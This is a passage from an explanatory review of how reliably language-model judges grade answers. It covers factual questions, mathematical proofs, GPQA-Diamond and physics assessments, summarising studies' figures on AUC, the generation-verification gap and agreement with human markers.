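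Errors of this size change test results considerably. If such labels give a model an accuracy of 60%, its true accuracy is 0.96 × 60% + 0.30 × 40%, or about 70%. The errors also make judges look worse than they are. A perfect judge would accept 96% of the answers labelled correct and 30% of those labelled incorrect, for an AUC of ½ (1 + 0.96 − 0.30) = 0.83. Some published AUCs for factual questions may therefore be too low, depending on how the researchers labelled the answers.

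A judge that sees only the incomplete list marks down correct answers that the list omits. Feng and colleagues tested three such judges, all running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The best gave wrong answers an average score of 0.03 out of 1, but correct answers only 0.80. Their alternative, FactForm, accepts any answer that matches the list. Otherwise it consults a short Wikipedia-based note that a model has prepared from the question alone. If the note doesn't settle the matter, it uses the judge's own opinion. FactForm gave correct answers an average of 0.92 and wrong ones 0.07. Its AUC was 0.985, compared with 0.894 for the judge that saw only the list.

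Most of that improvement remained when Feng and colleagues removed the Wikipedia notes and left the judge with the list and its own knowledge. The average error, weighting correct and wrong answers equally, was 0.112 for the list-only judge, 0.087 without the notes and 0.077 with them. So the judge's own knowledge is still useful when it has a key, provided the key is incomplete. On answers that the existing labels marked correct, the list-only judge had a lower error than FactForm (0.19 compared with 0.24). FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer, and with GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge its average error was no lower than that of the list-only judges.

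### What the comparison still requires

Once a judge has an answer key, much of the remaining work on factual questions is recognising other names and wordings for the listed answers. In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, exact matching missed 48 of 115 correct answers. Counting any answer that contained a listed one as correct reduced the misses to 19 but accepted two of the 26 wrong answers. A language model should handle most of these cases easily, since recognising another name for something usually takes less knowledge than answering the question.

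Granularity, or how specific an answer must be, is harder because it is a matter of convention. Thakur and colleagues told their human graders to mark "December" as incorrect if the reference was "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" if the addition was true. Graders in other projects are more lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, human raters accepted answers that were less specific than the official answer but consistent with it, while the judge often rejected them. Overall, the judge accepted 85% of the answers the raters considered correct and rejected 97% of the others. Neither a key nor more knowledge can settle such disagreements, so the instructions have to state how specific an answer must be. Feng and colleagues also ran four earlier graders twice and found that verdicts such as "less specific" or "partly correct" were among the least repeatable.

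Measured quantities need a similar rule about precision, because without one a judge would have to decide whether 16.5% matches 16.7%. Han and colleagues gave their judges a tolerance along with the key: 1% for a value from a single paper, 5% for a median, and an exact match for a count. For comparisons and trends, an answer had to have the right direction and a size within 25%.

In mathematics, software can do much of the comparison. The expressions √(3 + 2√2) and 1 + √2 look different, but squaring the second gives 3 + 2√2, and a program can confirm that they are equal. The grading procedure in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) compares mathematical answers symbolically and uses a language model only if the reference is a description in words. For search questions, it first checks for an exact match and sends the answers that fail to the judge. This order prevents the judge from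 misgrading answers that simple rules can settle.

An answer key that gives only the final result can't show whether a response's steps are valid. In the finance and mathematics test, annotators had to reject a response with the right result if its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference, although they could allow rounding differences. A judge that compares only final answers would accept such a response.

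Comparing an answer with the key is hardest when both are mathematical statements. Deciding whether two theorems are equivalent may require proving that each implies the other. When grading free-text answers to research questions, a judge could therefore be given the correct theorem and still lack the mathematics to recognise the same result in another form. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a judge with a key only has to check which option the model chose.

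## Is an answer easier to check than to find?

In the re-solving model, a judge has to solve a question to grade an answer to it, but some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, finding a root of x³ − 4x² − 11x + 30 = 0 takes algebra or trial and error, while checking x = 5 takes only arithmetic: 125 − 100 − 55 + 30 = 0. x = 4 fails because it gives −14. A judge that can do this arithmetic would accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one, for an AUC of 1, even if it couldn't find a root itself.

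Sonnet's scores were useful on factual questions but had an AUC of 0.457 on research mathematics, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. We would expect the opposite if most answers were easier to check than to find. Judges could then grade well beyond their own ability, and mathematics should be their best subject. Factual questions should be harder to grade, since nobody can work out a person's date of birth from the question.

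### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. Studies measure it in different ways. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the accuracy gained by filtering. A model answers a question many times, a judge (often the same model) scores the answers, and only the high-scoring ones are kept. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

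For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the gap follows from its two error rates. If a share x of the answers to a question is correct, then

gap = x(1 − x)(TPR − FPR) / (share of answers accepted)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 correct and 30 wrong ones. About 52% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 40% of all answers, so the gap is about 12 percentage points.

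The gap is positive only if TPR is greater than FPR, which is also the condition for an AUC above 0.5. Since the definition applies the filter to each question separately, a score that reflects only the question's difficulty produces no gap. The gap also contains the factor x(1 − x), which is zero if a model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong. Even a perfect judge can't improve the model's accuracy on such a question.

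Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 128 answers per question. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the smallest mostly had none. For Qwen-2 72B, apparently on GSM8K, three checking methods each gave a gap of between 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points, and the gap was 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

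Song and colleagues also tried Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. Checking a completed grid only requires confirming that every row, column and block contains each number once. Qwen-2 72B got 8.8% of its attempts right, and filtering raised that to 25.8%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. A check that is simple in principle still takes some skill to carry out, and Song and colleagues suggest that models' training data contains far more checking of mathematics than of Sudoku.

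### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Song and colleagues expected models to be no better at checking factual answers than at finding them, because a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't. On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 14%, 29% and 41% correctly. Filtering the answers changed these figures by less than one percentage point.

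Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap, in an experiment that controlled what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease) and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. As training went on, they tested recall by asking for the answer, and recognition by asking whether a proposed answer was correct.

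In all the model families, at both sizes, models learned to recognise facts before they could recall them. At some stages, recognition was well above chance while recall was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, although Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. When the models went on to train on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, but recognition declined more slowly and levelled off.

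A judge may also accept an outdated answer even when it can produce the current one. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to the invented facts and continued training the models with only the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to check them, presumably because no training text had contradicted the old one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this problem with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly music chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

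Davidson and colleagues couldn't control the training data of these larger models, so they compared topics with different amounts of written coverage: S&P 500 closing prices, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, from 2002 to 2024. The results fell into three stages. With very little coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognise a fact. With more, they could recognise facts that they often failed to recall, and with plenty, they could do both. Recent events and widely covered topics were at later stages, and lottery numbers never fully reached the last one.

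Basketball scores from around 2013 were in the middle stage. GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of them, accepted 80% of the correct scores (the TPR) and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.84. With a competence of 0.5, the re-solving model predicts a TPR of 0.50 and an AUC of at most 0.75. Both differences exceed the margins of error. Implausible wrong scores could have raised the AUC, but they can't explain the high TPR. This is good evidence that a judge can grade facts it can't recall. Recognition may also help explain why Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-8B exceeded their predicted limits on the factual questions in Chen and colleagues' experiment, although question difficulty could explain that too.

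The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers. A model that recognises a fact but never recalls it can confirm the correct answer if a user proposes it. But none of the model's own attempts will contain that answer, so filtering them can't select it. A model is also likely to find its own wrong answers plausible, which makes them hard for it to reject.

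Song and colleagues also used older models, and their main results on facts came from scoring answers without written reasoning. The lack of reasoning probably matters less, since Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning barely changed how well GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 recognised facts overall.

A judge that grades another model's answers is somewhere between these two situations. The answers can include facts that the judge recognises but can't recall. This helps less if the other model's wrong answers also look plausible to the judge.

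### What there is to check in mathematics

A judge may receive a bare final answer, an answer with its derivation, or a full proof. A bare answer is easy to check only if the question supplies a condition to test it against. A judge can check a root by substituting it into the equation, but has no such test for the number of ways a knight can cross a chessboard.

A small change to a question can remove most of the advantage of checking over finding. Suppose the question about the cubic equation asks for its largest root. The answer x = 2 passes the substitution test, since 8 − 16 − 22 + 30 = 0, but it is wrong because 5 is also a root. To reject 2, the judge has to find a larger root, and to accept 5, it has to show that no larger root exists, and either task is close to solving the question.

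A derivation gives the judge more to work with, because one false step can be enough to reject it. But a correct final answer can follow from a bad derivation. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, give a problem that asks for the largest constant C such that, for all real numbers a, b and c,

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

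Setting a, b and c to ½ gives 3√2/2, which is the correct answer. But this single case shows only that C can't be larger. A proof must also show that the expression never falls below 3√2/2.

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models on 200 new inequality problems, first grading only the final answer and then adding four judges that checked the steps for generalising from an example, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. Requiring sound steps lowered accuracy by as much as 65.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 got only 8% of the problems fully right. The four judges agreed with human labels on 71% to 96% of a smaller set of solutions, and errors of that size are unlikely to account for most of the drop.

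If the labels record only whether the final answer is right, a judge that correctly rejects a bad derivation of a right answer counts as wrong, which lowers its AUC. A judge that ignores the derivation and compares final answers would get a higher AUC on those labels, although it would be useless for checking proofs.

A full proof may have no final answer to compare, and every step has to hold, so a judge's small errors add up. If the judge wrongly faults 5% of valid steps, independently of each other, it will accept a valid ten-step proof only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). It can avoid this by being lenient, but then it will miss real errors.

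### Do models check steps better than they write them?

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested this on 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of those solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and found 58% of the steps correct. Twenty-nine models then judged the same steps and solutions. A solution counted as correct only if all its steps were.

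The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Individual steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The weakest judges accepted almost every step. The judges' ranking roughly followed how well they solve difficult mathematics, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need a minimum level of solving ability. The figures for whole solutions are higher partly because a judge can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason and still be counted as right.

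The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps a model wrote correctly with the share it judged correctly. The share judged correctly was higher on all but a few problems, which they take as a sign that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it grades.

That comparison is a weak test. A judge that called every step correct would be right exactly as often as the steps were, so a higher accuracy only shows that the judge did better than accepting everything. Where most steps are wrong, a judge could also pass by rejecting everything. And because an error makes the later steps that depend on it wrong too, finding one mistake can show the judge that several steps are wrong. The balanced accuracies in the table are stronger evidence, and they show that GPT-5 could check these solutions well.

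Checking steps also takes effort. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased the harmonic mean of its true positive and true negative rates on steps from 61% to 75%. Taking a majority vote over several quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

### Students' solutions

School mathematics should be easy for current judges, since the best models solve nearly all of it. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam solutions from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and had language models write another 224 for the same problems. Experts marked both sets step by step. Four LLM judges received the problem, the reference solution and the marking scheme.

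| Judge | Students: exact mark | Students: off by 2 or more | Models: exact mark | Models: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, the two human marks matched exactly in 82% of cases and never differed by two or more. An ambiguous marking scheme therefore doesn't fully explain the judges' errors.

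Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two. In 26 cases, they disagreed about how heavily to penalise an error, and Gemini often gave the higher mark. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic that the experts penalised more. In one solution, a student simplified an expression to 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and the expert gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini identified the mistake but gave 11, because it credited later work based on the wrong function. Another student found the correct area of a triangle but left out required steps. The expert gave 9 marks, while Gemini gave 14 on the grounds that the student must have done the missing algebra.

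In the first case, Gemini could check the mathematics but followed a different marking convention. That difference matters less when a judge only has to mark an answer right or wrong. The second case is more worrying, because Gemini treated a correct final answer as evidence for steps that weren't there.

The difference between students' and models' solutions is also hard to interpret, because the models that wrote the comparison set were small, and small models tend to make obvious mistakes. Untidy presentation does not seem to be the main reason the students' solutions were misjudged. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 of the most badly misjudged ones in a standard format, and 89% of the marks were still off by at least two.

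### Why research mathematics with answer options is hard to check

Checking has few of its usual advantages on the mathematics questions that Sonnet judged, which probably come from LiveMathematicianBench. Each option is a general statement, such as a theorem with a particular constant or exponent, so Sonnet usually cannot check it by substituting a value into the problem. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved conjectures, notes that most open research problems call for a proof of a general statement instead of an object that a program can check, so checking an answer is no easier than finding it. A single counterexample would disprove a false statement, but finding one can be as hard as solving the original problem.

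The wrong options that are true but weaker than the correct one are like the answer x = 2 to the question about the largest root, because they are wrong in what they leave out.

Answer options also let a model answer correctly without sound reasoning, by guessing. Haiku chose the correct option in 87 of its 210 answers, or 41%. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random among five options, it knew the answer 27% of the time and guessed correctly another 15% of the time. About a third of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses. A judge that accepted only sound reasoning would reject those along with all the wrong answers, and its AUC would be about 0.82. Lucky guesses alone therefore can't explain Sonnet's chance-level result.

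More likely, Sonnet couldn't judge whether the statements or the reasoning behind them were right, so it had to rely on its own ability to choose the correct option, which was close to chance. The judges that did better than chance in the study by Son and colleagues didn't face ready-made wrong options.

### Do better mathematicians make better judges?

Sonnet's result is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do. Pandit and colleagues note that by 2025 GPT-5 Pro had already scored at least 96.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where answers are whole numbers. A judge that accurate could solve each problem itself and compare answers. For a competence of 0.965, the re-solving model gives an AUC of up to 0.98.

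Proofs are different. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the same models write proofs for university-level problems and judge, without a reference proof, 888 model-written proofs that experts had graded. The balanced accuracies below follow from the published error rates.

| Judge | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
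|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 82.5% | 66.9% | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 0.67 |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but was no better at judging proofs. These figures probably understate how well judges do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller model had given different verdicts across repeated attempts.

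They also compared proving with judging proofs on the same 31 problems from doctoral exams, counting a rejection as correct only if the judge gave a sound reason. Across 11 models and settings, proving ability had a rank correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs and −0.49 with accepting valid ones. Better provers tended to be better at finding errors, but they also tended to reject more valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap.

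Training a judge on graded proofs can improve its judgments more than switching to a model that is better at writing proofs. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which proved only 27% of the undergraduate problems, on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs. They had it check each proof eight times and accept the proof only if all eight verdicts agreed. On 94 proofs kept out of training, its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.5 with a single check.

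A reference solution helps with proofs too, although less than it helps with short answers. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions to mark from 0 to 7. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The best LLM judge reached 0.53 without help and stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues attribute the low figure without help to the judge having to work out a correct solution first, as in the re-solving model.

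*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 1,000 competition proofs with reference solutions, the best cheap judges did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at deciding whether a proof passed. In an earlier study without reference solutions, cheap judges trailed the strongest models by about 10%.

At research level, careful instructions have had mixed results. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a structured checking procedure reduced wrong acceptances of proofs written in ordinary language by a factor of up to 2.5. But the judges also wrongly rejected more of these proofs, and their overall agreement with human graders didn't improve. For proofs that relied on computer code, the procedure raised agreement on the code from 54.2% to 63.3%.

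Writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, avoids much of this difficulty. OEIS Open uses Lean for that reason, and an accepted proof there is definitive. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

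## What do results on graduate-level science show?

A science exam question can require recall, derivation or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, contrast two chemistry questions. One requires calculating how much oxygen 49 grams of potassium chlorate releases, then using the result to identify a metal. The other is about which of several molecules has a particular symmetry, and a solver who knows the definition can answer it by checking each option.

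Li and colleagues also measured how much knowledge and reasoning each contribute. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, solve questions from GPQA, the larger set that includes GPQA-Diamond. They then extracted the general facts from its reasoning and gave them to two smaller models along with the questions. They also trained versions of the smaller models on worked mathematics, which gave them practice in reasoning but little new science. The table shows the percentage of GPQA questions answered correctly.

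| Model | Alone | With the facts | After mathematics training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1 | 43.6 | 36.2 | 53.8 |

The facts helped more than the training, and the two together helped most. Part of the benefit may come from how the facts were selected, because a list of relevant facts hints at how to solve the question. The small models already knew many such facts. Qwen2.5-7B got 72% right when Li and colleagues quizzed it on facts that its mathematics-trained version had used. A judge may therefore fail on a science question because it lacks a fact, doesn't think of it, or reasons badly from it.

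### GPQA-Diamond

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions in GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, although they had web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. People with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%. GPQA-Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

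GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA-Diamond when it came out. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. By the re-solving formula, a judge with a competence of 0.963 could reach an AUC of 0.975. Sonnet's 0.735 is therefore not a limit on how well judges can grade graduate science, although some of the newer models' success may come from having seen the questions in training.

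### Removing the answer options

Many of these questions need their multiple-choice options. The sample question in Inspect's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test with a British government toolkit, asks which of four energy differences would let someone tell two quantum states apart. Only one option is large enough, but without the options any sufficiently large value is correct. A judge that compared answers with the one value in the answer key would reject most correct answers. A judge without the key could do better by calculating the minimum difference.

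Chandak and colleagues had two annotators look for GPQA-Diamond questions that were specific enough to answer without answer options and had only one correct answer. Of the 198 questions, 126 qualified. On these, models scored over 20% lower in free text than with options, and the best model reached 60%.

If judges grade by re-solving the question, they should rarely accept a wrong free-text answer. But when DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini graded without a reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers they had accepted. Part of that imbalance is due to how many answers were wrong. The rest suggests that the judges made the same mistakes as the answering models or went by how plausible the answers looked. When given the reference answer, even the small Qwen3-4B agreed with human graders nearly as well as the graders agreed with each other.

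### How competent is Sonnet?

The re-solving model requires an estimate of the judge's competence, and Chen and colleagues obtained four different estimates for Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond. The table also gives the highest AUC that the formula allows for each estimate when questions have four answer options.

| How competence was estimated | Sonnet | Highest AUC | Haiku | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
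| Finished attempts only | 0.840 | 0.893 | – | – |
| All attempts, unfinished ones counted as failures | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.540 | 0.694 |
| Similar questions from SuperGPQA | 0.547 | 0.698 | 0.353 | 0.569 |
| Worked back from the judge's grading | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.794 |

The largest drop, from 0.840 to 0.626, comes entirely from counting unfinished attempts as wrong instead of excluding them. Sonnet ran out of tokens on about a quarter of its attempts. Models tend to run out on questions they can't solve, so excluding those attempts makes the remaining set easier. The same change in scoring lowers DeepSeek-V4-flash's score from 94.8% to 73.0%. Sonnet might have solved some of the unfinished questions with more tokens, so 0.626 measures its performance only within that token limit.

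GPQA-Diamond is also public, so a model may have seen its questions in training and remember answers it could not work out. Chen and colleagues therefore tested Sonnet on the hard physics, chemistry and biology questions in *SuperGPQA* (2025), a larger and newer collection covering 285 graduate disciplines. They reasoned that a model is less likely to have memorised any particular question there. Sonnet scored 0.547, which is 7.9 points lower than on GPQA-Diamond, and they treat the difference as a rough estimate of how much memory had helped.

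That difference is uncertain. The SuperGPQA scores match 82 and 53 correct answers out of 150, which suggests that the test had 150 questions. If so, the difference has a standard error of about five points and could be due to chance. Guessing also helps more on GPQA-Diamond, where it gives 25%, than on SuperGPQA, where it gives about 10%. If Sonnet left the same share of questions unfinished on both sets, correcting for lucky guesses reduces the difference to about six points. SuperGPQA's options also contain clues, which may cause an error in the other direction. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model that got 34% on SuperGPQA without seeing the questions.

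The last estimate avoids having the judge answer questions at all. Chen and colleagues solved the AUC formula for c:

c = [(k − 1)(2 × AUC − 1) + 1] / k

With four options, an AUC of 0.735 gives an estimate of (3 × 0.47 + 1)/4 = 0.602. Memorised answers should affect this estimate differently, since the judge is grading instead of answering. Chen and colleagues take its closeness to 0.626 and 0.547 as evidence that Sonnet's real competence is well below 0.840.

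The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A standard error of 0.04 in the AUC becomes 0.06 in the competence, so the grading result is compatible with a competence anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.72. The calculation also assumes that the judge grades exactly as in the re-solving model. A judge that could solve 84% of the questions but gave noisy scores, or shared many of the answering model's mistakes, could also have an AUC of 0.735. Even without the agreement, the scoring rule is reason enough to distrust the figure of 0.840.

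### Why Haiku's estimates disagree

Haiku's competence on SuperGPQA is 0.353, but the value inferred from its grading is 0.691. Haiku would be a poor judge if the lower figure were taken at face value, but a useful one if the higher figure were.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that seeing a candidate answer and its reasoning helps a judge solve the question, which is also how they explain why Haiku's AUC exceeds its predicted limit. They add that this may help a weaker judge more, which would explain why only Haiku's estimates are so far apart.

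The results from Li and colleagues only partly support this. Facts from a stronger model's reasoning raised the small models' scores by 12 to 15 points, but facts from a model's own reasoning changed them by about one point. Haiku was grading its own answers. SkillOpt's instructions may have led it to include something it wouldn't have thought of alone, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 34 points.

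Differences between the question sets probably contribute. If Haiku finished nearly all its attempts, correcting for lucky guesses lowers its GPQA-Diamond score from 0.540 to 0.387 and its SuperGPQA score from 0.353 to 0.281, which narrows the gap from 19 points to 11. The estimate from grading may also be too high, because it comes from a marginal AUC. Chen and colleagues conclude that the estimates are too far apart to give a single figure for Haiku.

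### Four kinds of work in physics

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, stayed within one science and varied the kind of work. The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They gave marks instead of right-or-wrong verdicts, and they marked four sets of work that people had already marked:

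- 771 answers to Durham University exam questions, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4
- 1,151 answers to school-exam and textbook questions, written by GPT-3.5
- 275 short essays by people and AI models on subjects such as the history of electricity, in 55 scripts of five essays each
- 1,400 plots that students and AI models had made for a laboratory course

DeepSeek and Grok did not mark the plots because they couldn't take images as input.

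Yeadon and colleagues focus on Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two markers put the work in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. A judge can match the average and spread of human marks while putting the work in the wrong order. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a judge that gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 has the right average and spread but a rank correlation of −1.

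The table shows the range across judges when they had no solution or marking scheme.

| Work | Rank correlation with human marks | How well human markers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| University exam answers | 0.61 to 0.69 | Not measured; question setters gave the marks |
| School and textbook answers | 0.72 to 0.85 | All three gave the same mark to 77% of answers |
| Essays | −0.01 to 0.15 | Average rank correlation of 0.05 between markers |
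| Plots | 0.84 to 0.91 | Rank correlation of about 0.8 |

Each exam and textbook question had only one answer, so differences in question difficulty may have raised these correlations, as they can raise a marginal AUC. The judges also gave marks without writing out their reasoning, which probably made them less accurate. In a pilot on the textbook and school questions, step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek's average error from 18.5% to 10.8% of the available marks.

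### Correct and false solutions

The judges also marked the 1,151 school and textbook answers with the official solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by changing the correct ones, for example by doubling a number or reversing its sign.

| Solution given to the judges | Average error, as a share of available marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
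| Correct | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| False | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.59 to 0.74 |

The correct solution helped every judge, though none matched the human markers, whose average error against the majority mark was 0.05. The false solution more than doubled the error for most of the judges, but they didn't follow it completely. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, they took off roughly 29% to 60% of the marks on average, whereas strict comparison with the false solution would usually have left no marks. This helps explain why the rank correlation stayed fairly high. Yeadon and colleagues describe the judges' reliance on the supplied solution as a weakness, but the judges had been instructed to mark strictly by it.

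Without the correct solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One of these answers was to a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 calculated the force from the water but left out the air pressure above it, so its answer was about a seventh of the correct value. When the judges had the correct solution, the number of such cases fell to 2.

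The solution did not help with the opposite error, in which every judge gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. These cases rose from 9 to 12. Some involved questions that asked for estimates, such as how many books a library could hold, where many answers are reasonable. In another case, the judges rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook's answer was 9.4.

A correct solution can also help LLM judges mark much longer problems if it comes with a detailed marking scheme. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*, had olympiad medallists mark five models' answers to the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads, which are worth 30 and 60 points. Given the official solutions and marking schemes, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro came within one point of the medallists' total for every model on both exams. Errors can cancel out in a total, but the judges' marks for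 individual parts also correlated strongly with the medallists' marks. The agreement may be slightly inflated, because Zhao and colleagues used the medallists' marks to refine the judging procedure.

### Why the essay result is hard to interpret

The human markers barely agreed with each other on the essays, so the judges' near-zero correlation there doesn't show that they are bad at marking essays. Averaging five markers helps, but a standard formula from test theory still puts the reliability of the average mark at only about 0.15, where 1 would mean no random error. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the markers had in common would have an expected correlation of only about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) with that average.

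The essays were also too similar in quality to rank easily. Yeadon and colleagues gave the judges five example scripts that ran from near the bottom of the human marks to near the top, yet the scripts' average marks ranged only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20. With these examples, the average difference between the five judges' combined mark and the human mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2 points out of 100, less than the 6.8 points by which two human markers typically differed. But the examples only corrected the general level of the judges' marks and did not help them tell which essays were better, as the rank correlation remained near zero.

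The judges' marks were not simply random either. DeepSeek's rankings of the essays in repeated runs correlated at more than 0.8 with each other, but at most 0.26 with the human ranking. It consistently ranked certain essays higher, but the human marks were too unreliable to show whether its rankings were worse than the markers'.

### Plots, and when disagreement is informative

Plots have features that a judge can check directly, such as labelled axes, units and a sensible scale. The judges and the people used the same 0-to-5 marking guide. The judges also saw the notebook text and code that came before each plot, which probably made the task easier than reading an unfamiliar graph.

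Some of the high correlation may come from the gap between student and AI submissions. Student submissions averaged 64.3 points out of 70 and AI submissions 40.7, so a judge could get much of the order right by recognising AI-made plots. Yeadon and colleagues think the judges responded to quality instead of style, but correlations within each group would be better evidence.

They also tested whether disagreement among the judges could identify marks that a person should check. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total error. On plots, this method worked no better than choosing at random, and on essays it did worse. When a question has one correct answer, two judges that disagree can't both be right, but small differences in marks for a plot or an essay may not mean that either judge is wrong. The method also misses errors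 that all the judges make, such as the one about the swimming pool.

Within physics, rank correlations ranged from about zero to 0.9 across the four sets, which suggests that the format of the work can matter as much as the subject. The sets also differ in who wrote the work, how much its quality varied and how reliable the human marks were, so the comparison doesn't isolate format. The free-text version of GPQA-Diamond gives better evidence of the effect of format, because the models faced the same questions with and without options. A judge's result on four-option physics questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it would grade free-text answers, even to the same questions.

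## What happens when the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it grades?

In the re-solving model, shared mistakes enter through the shared-error rate, ρ, the chance that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate answer:

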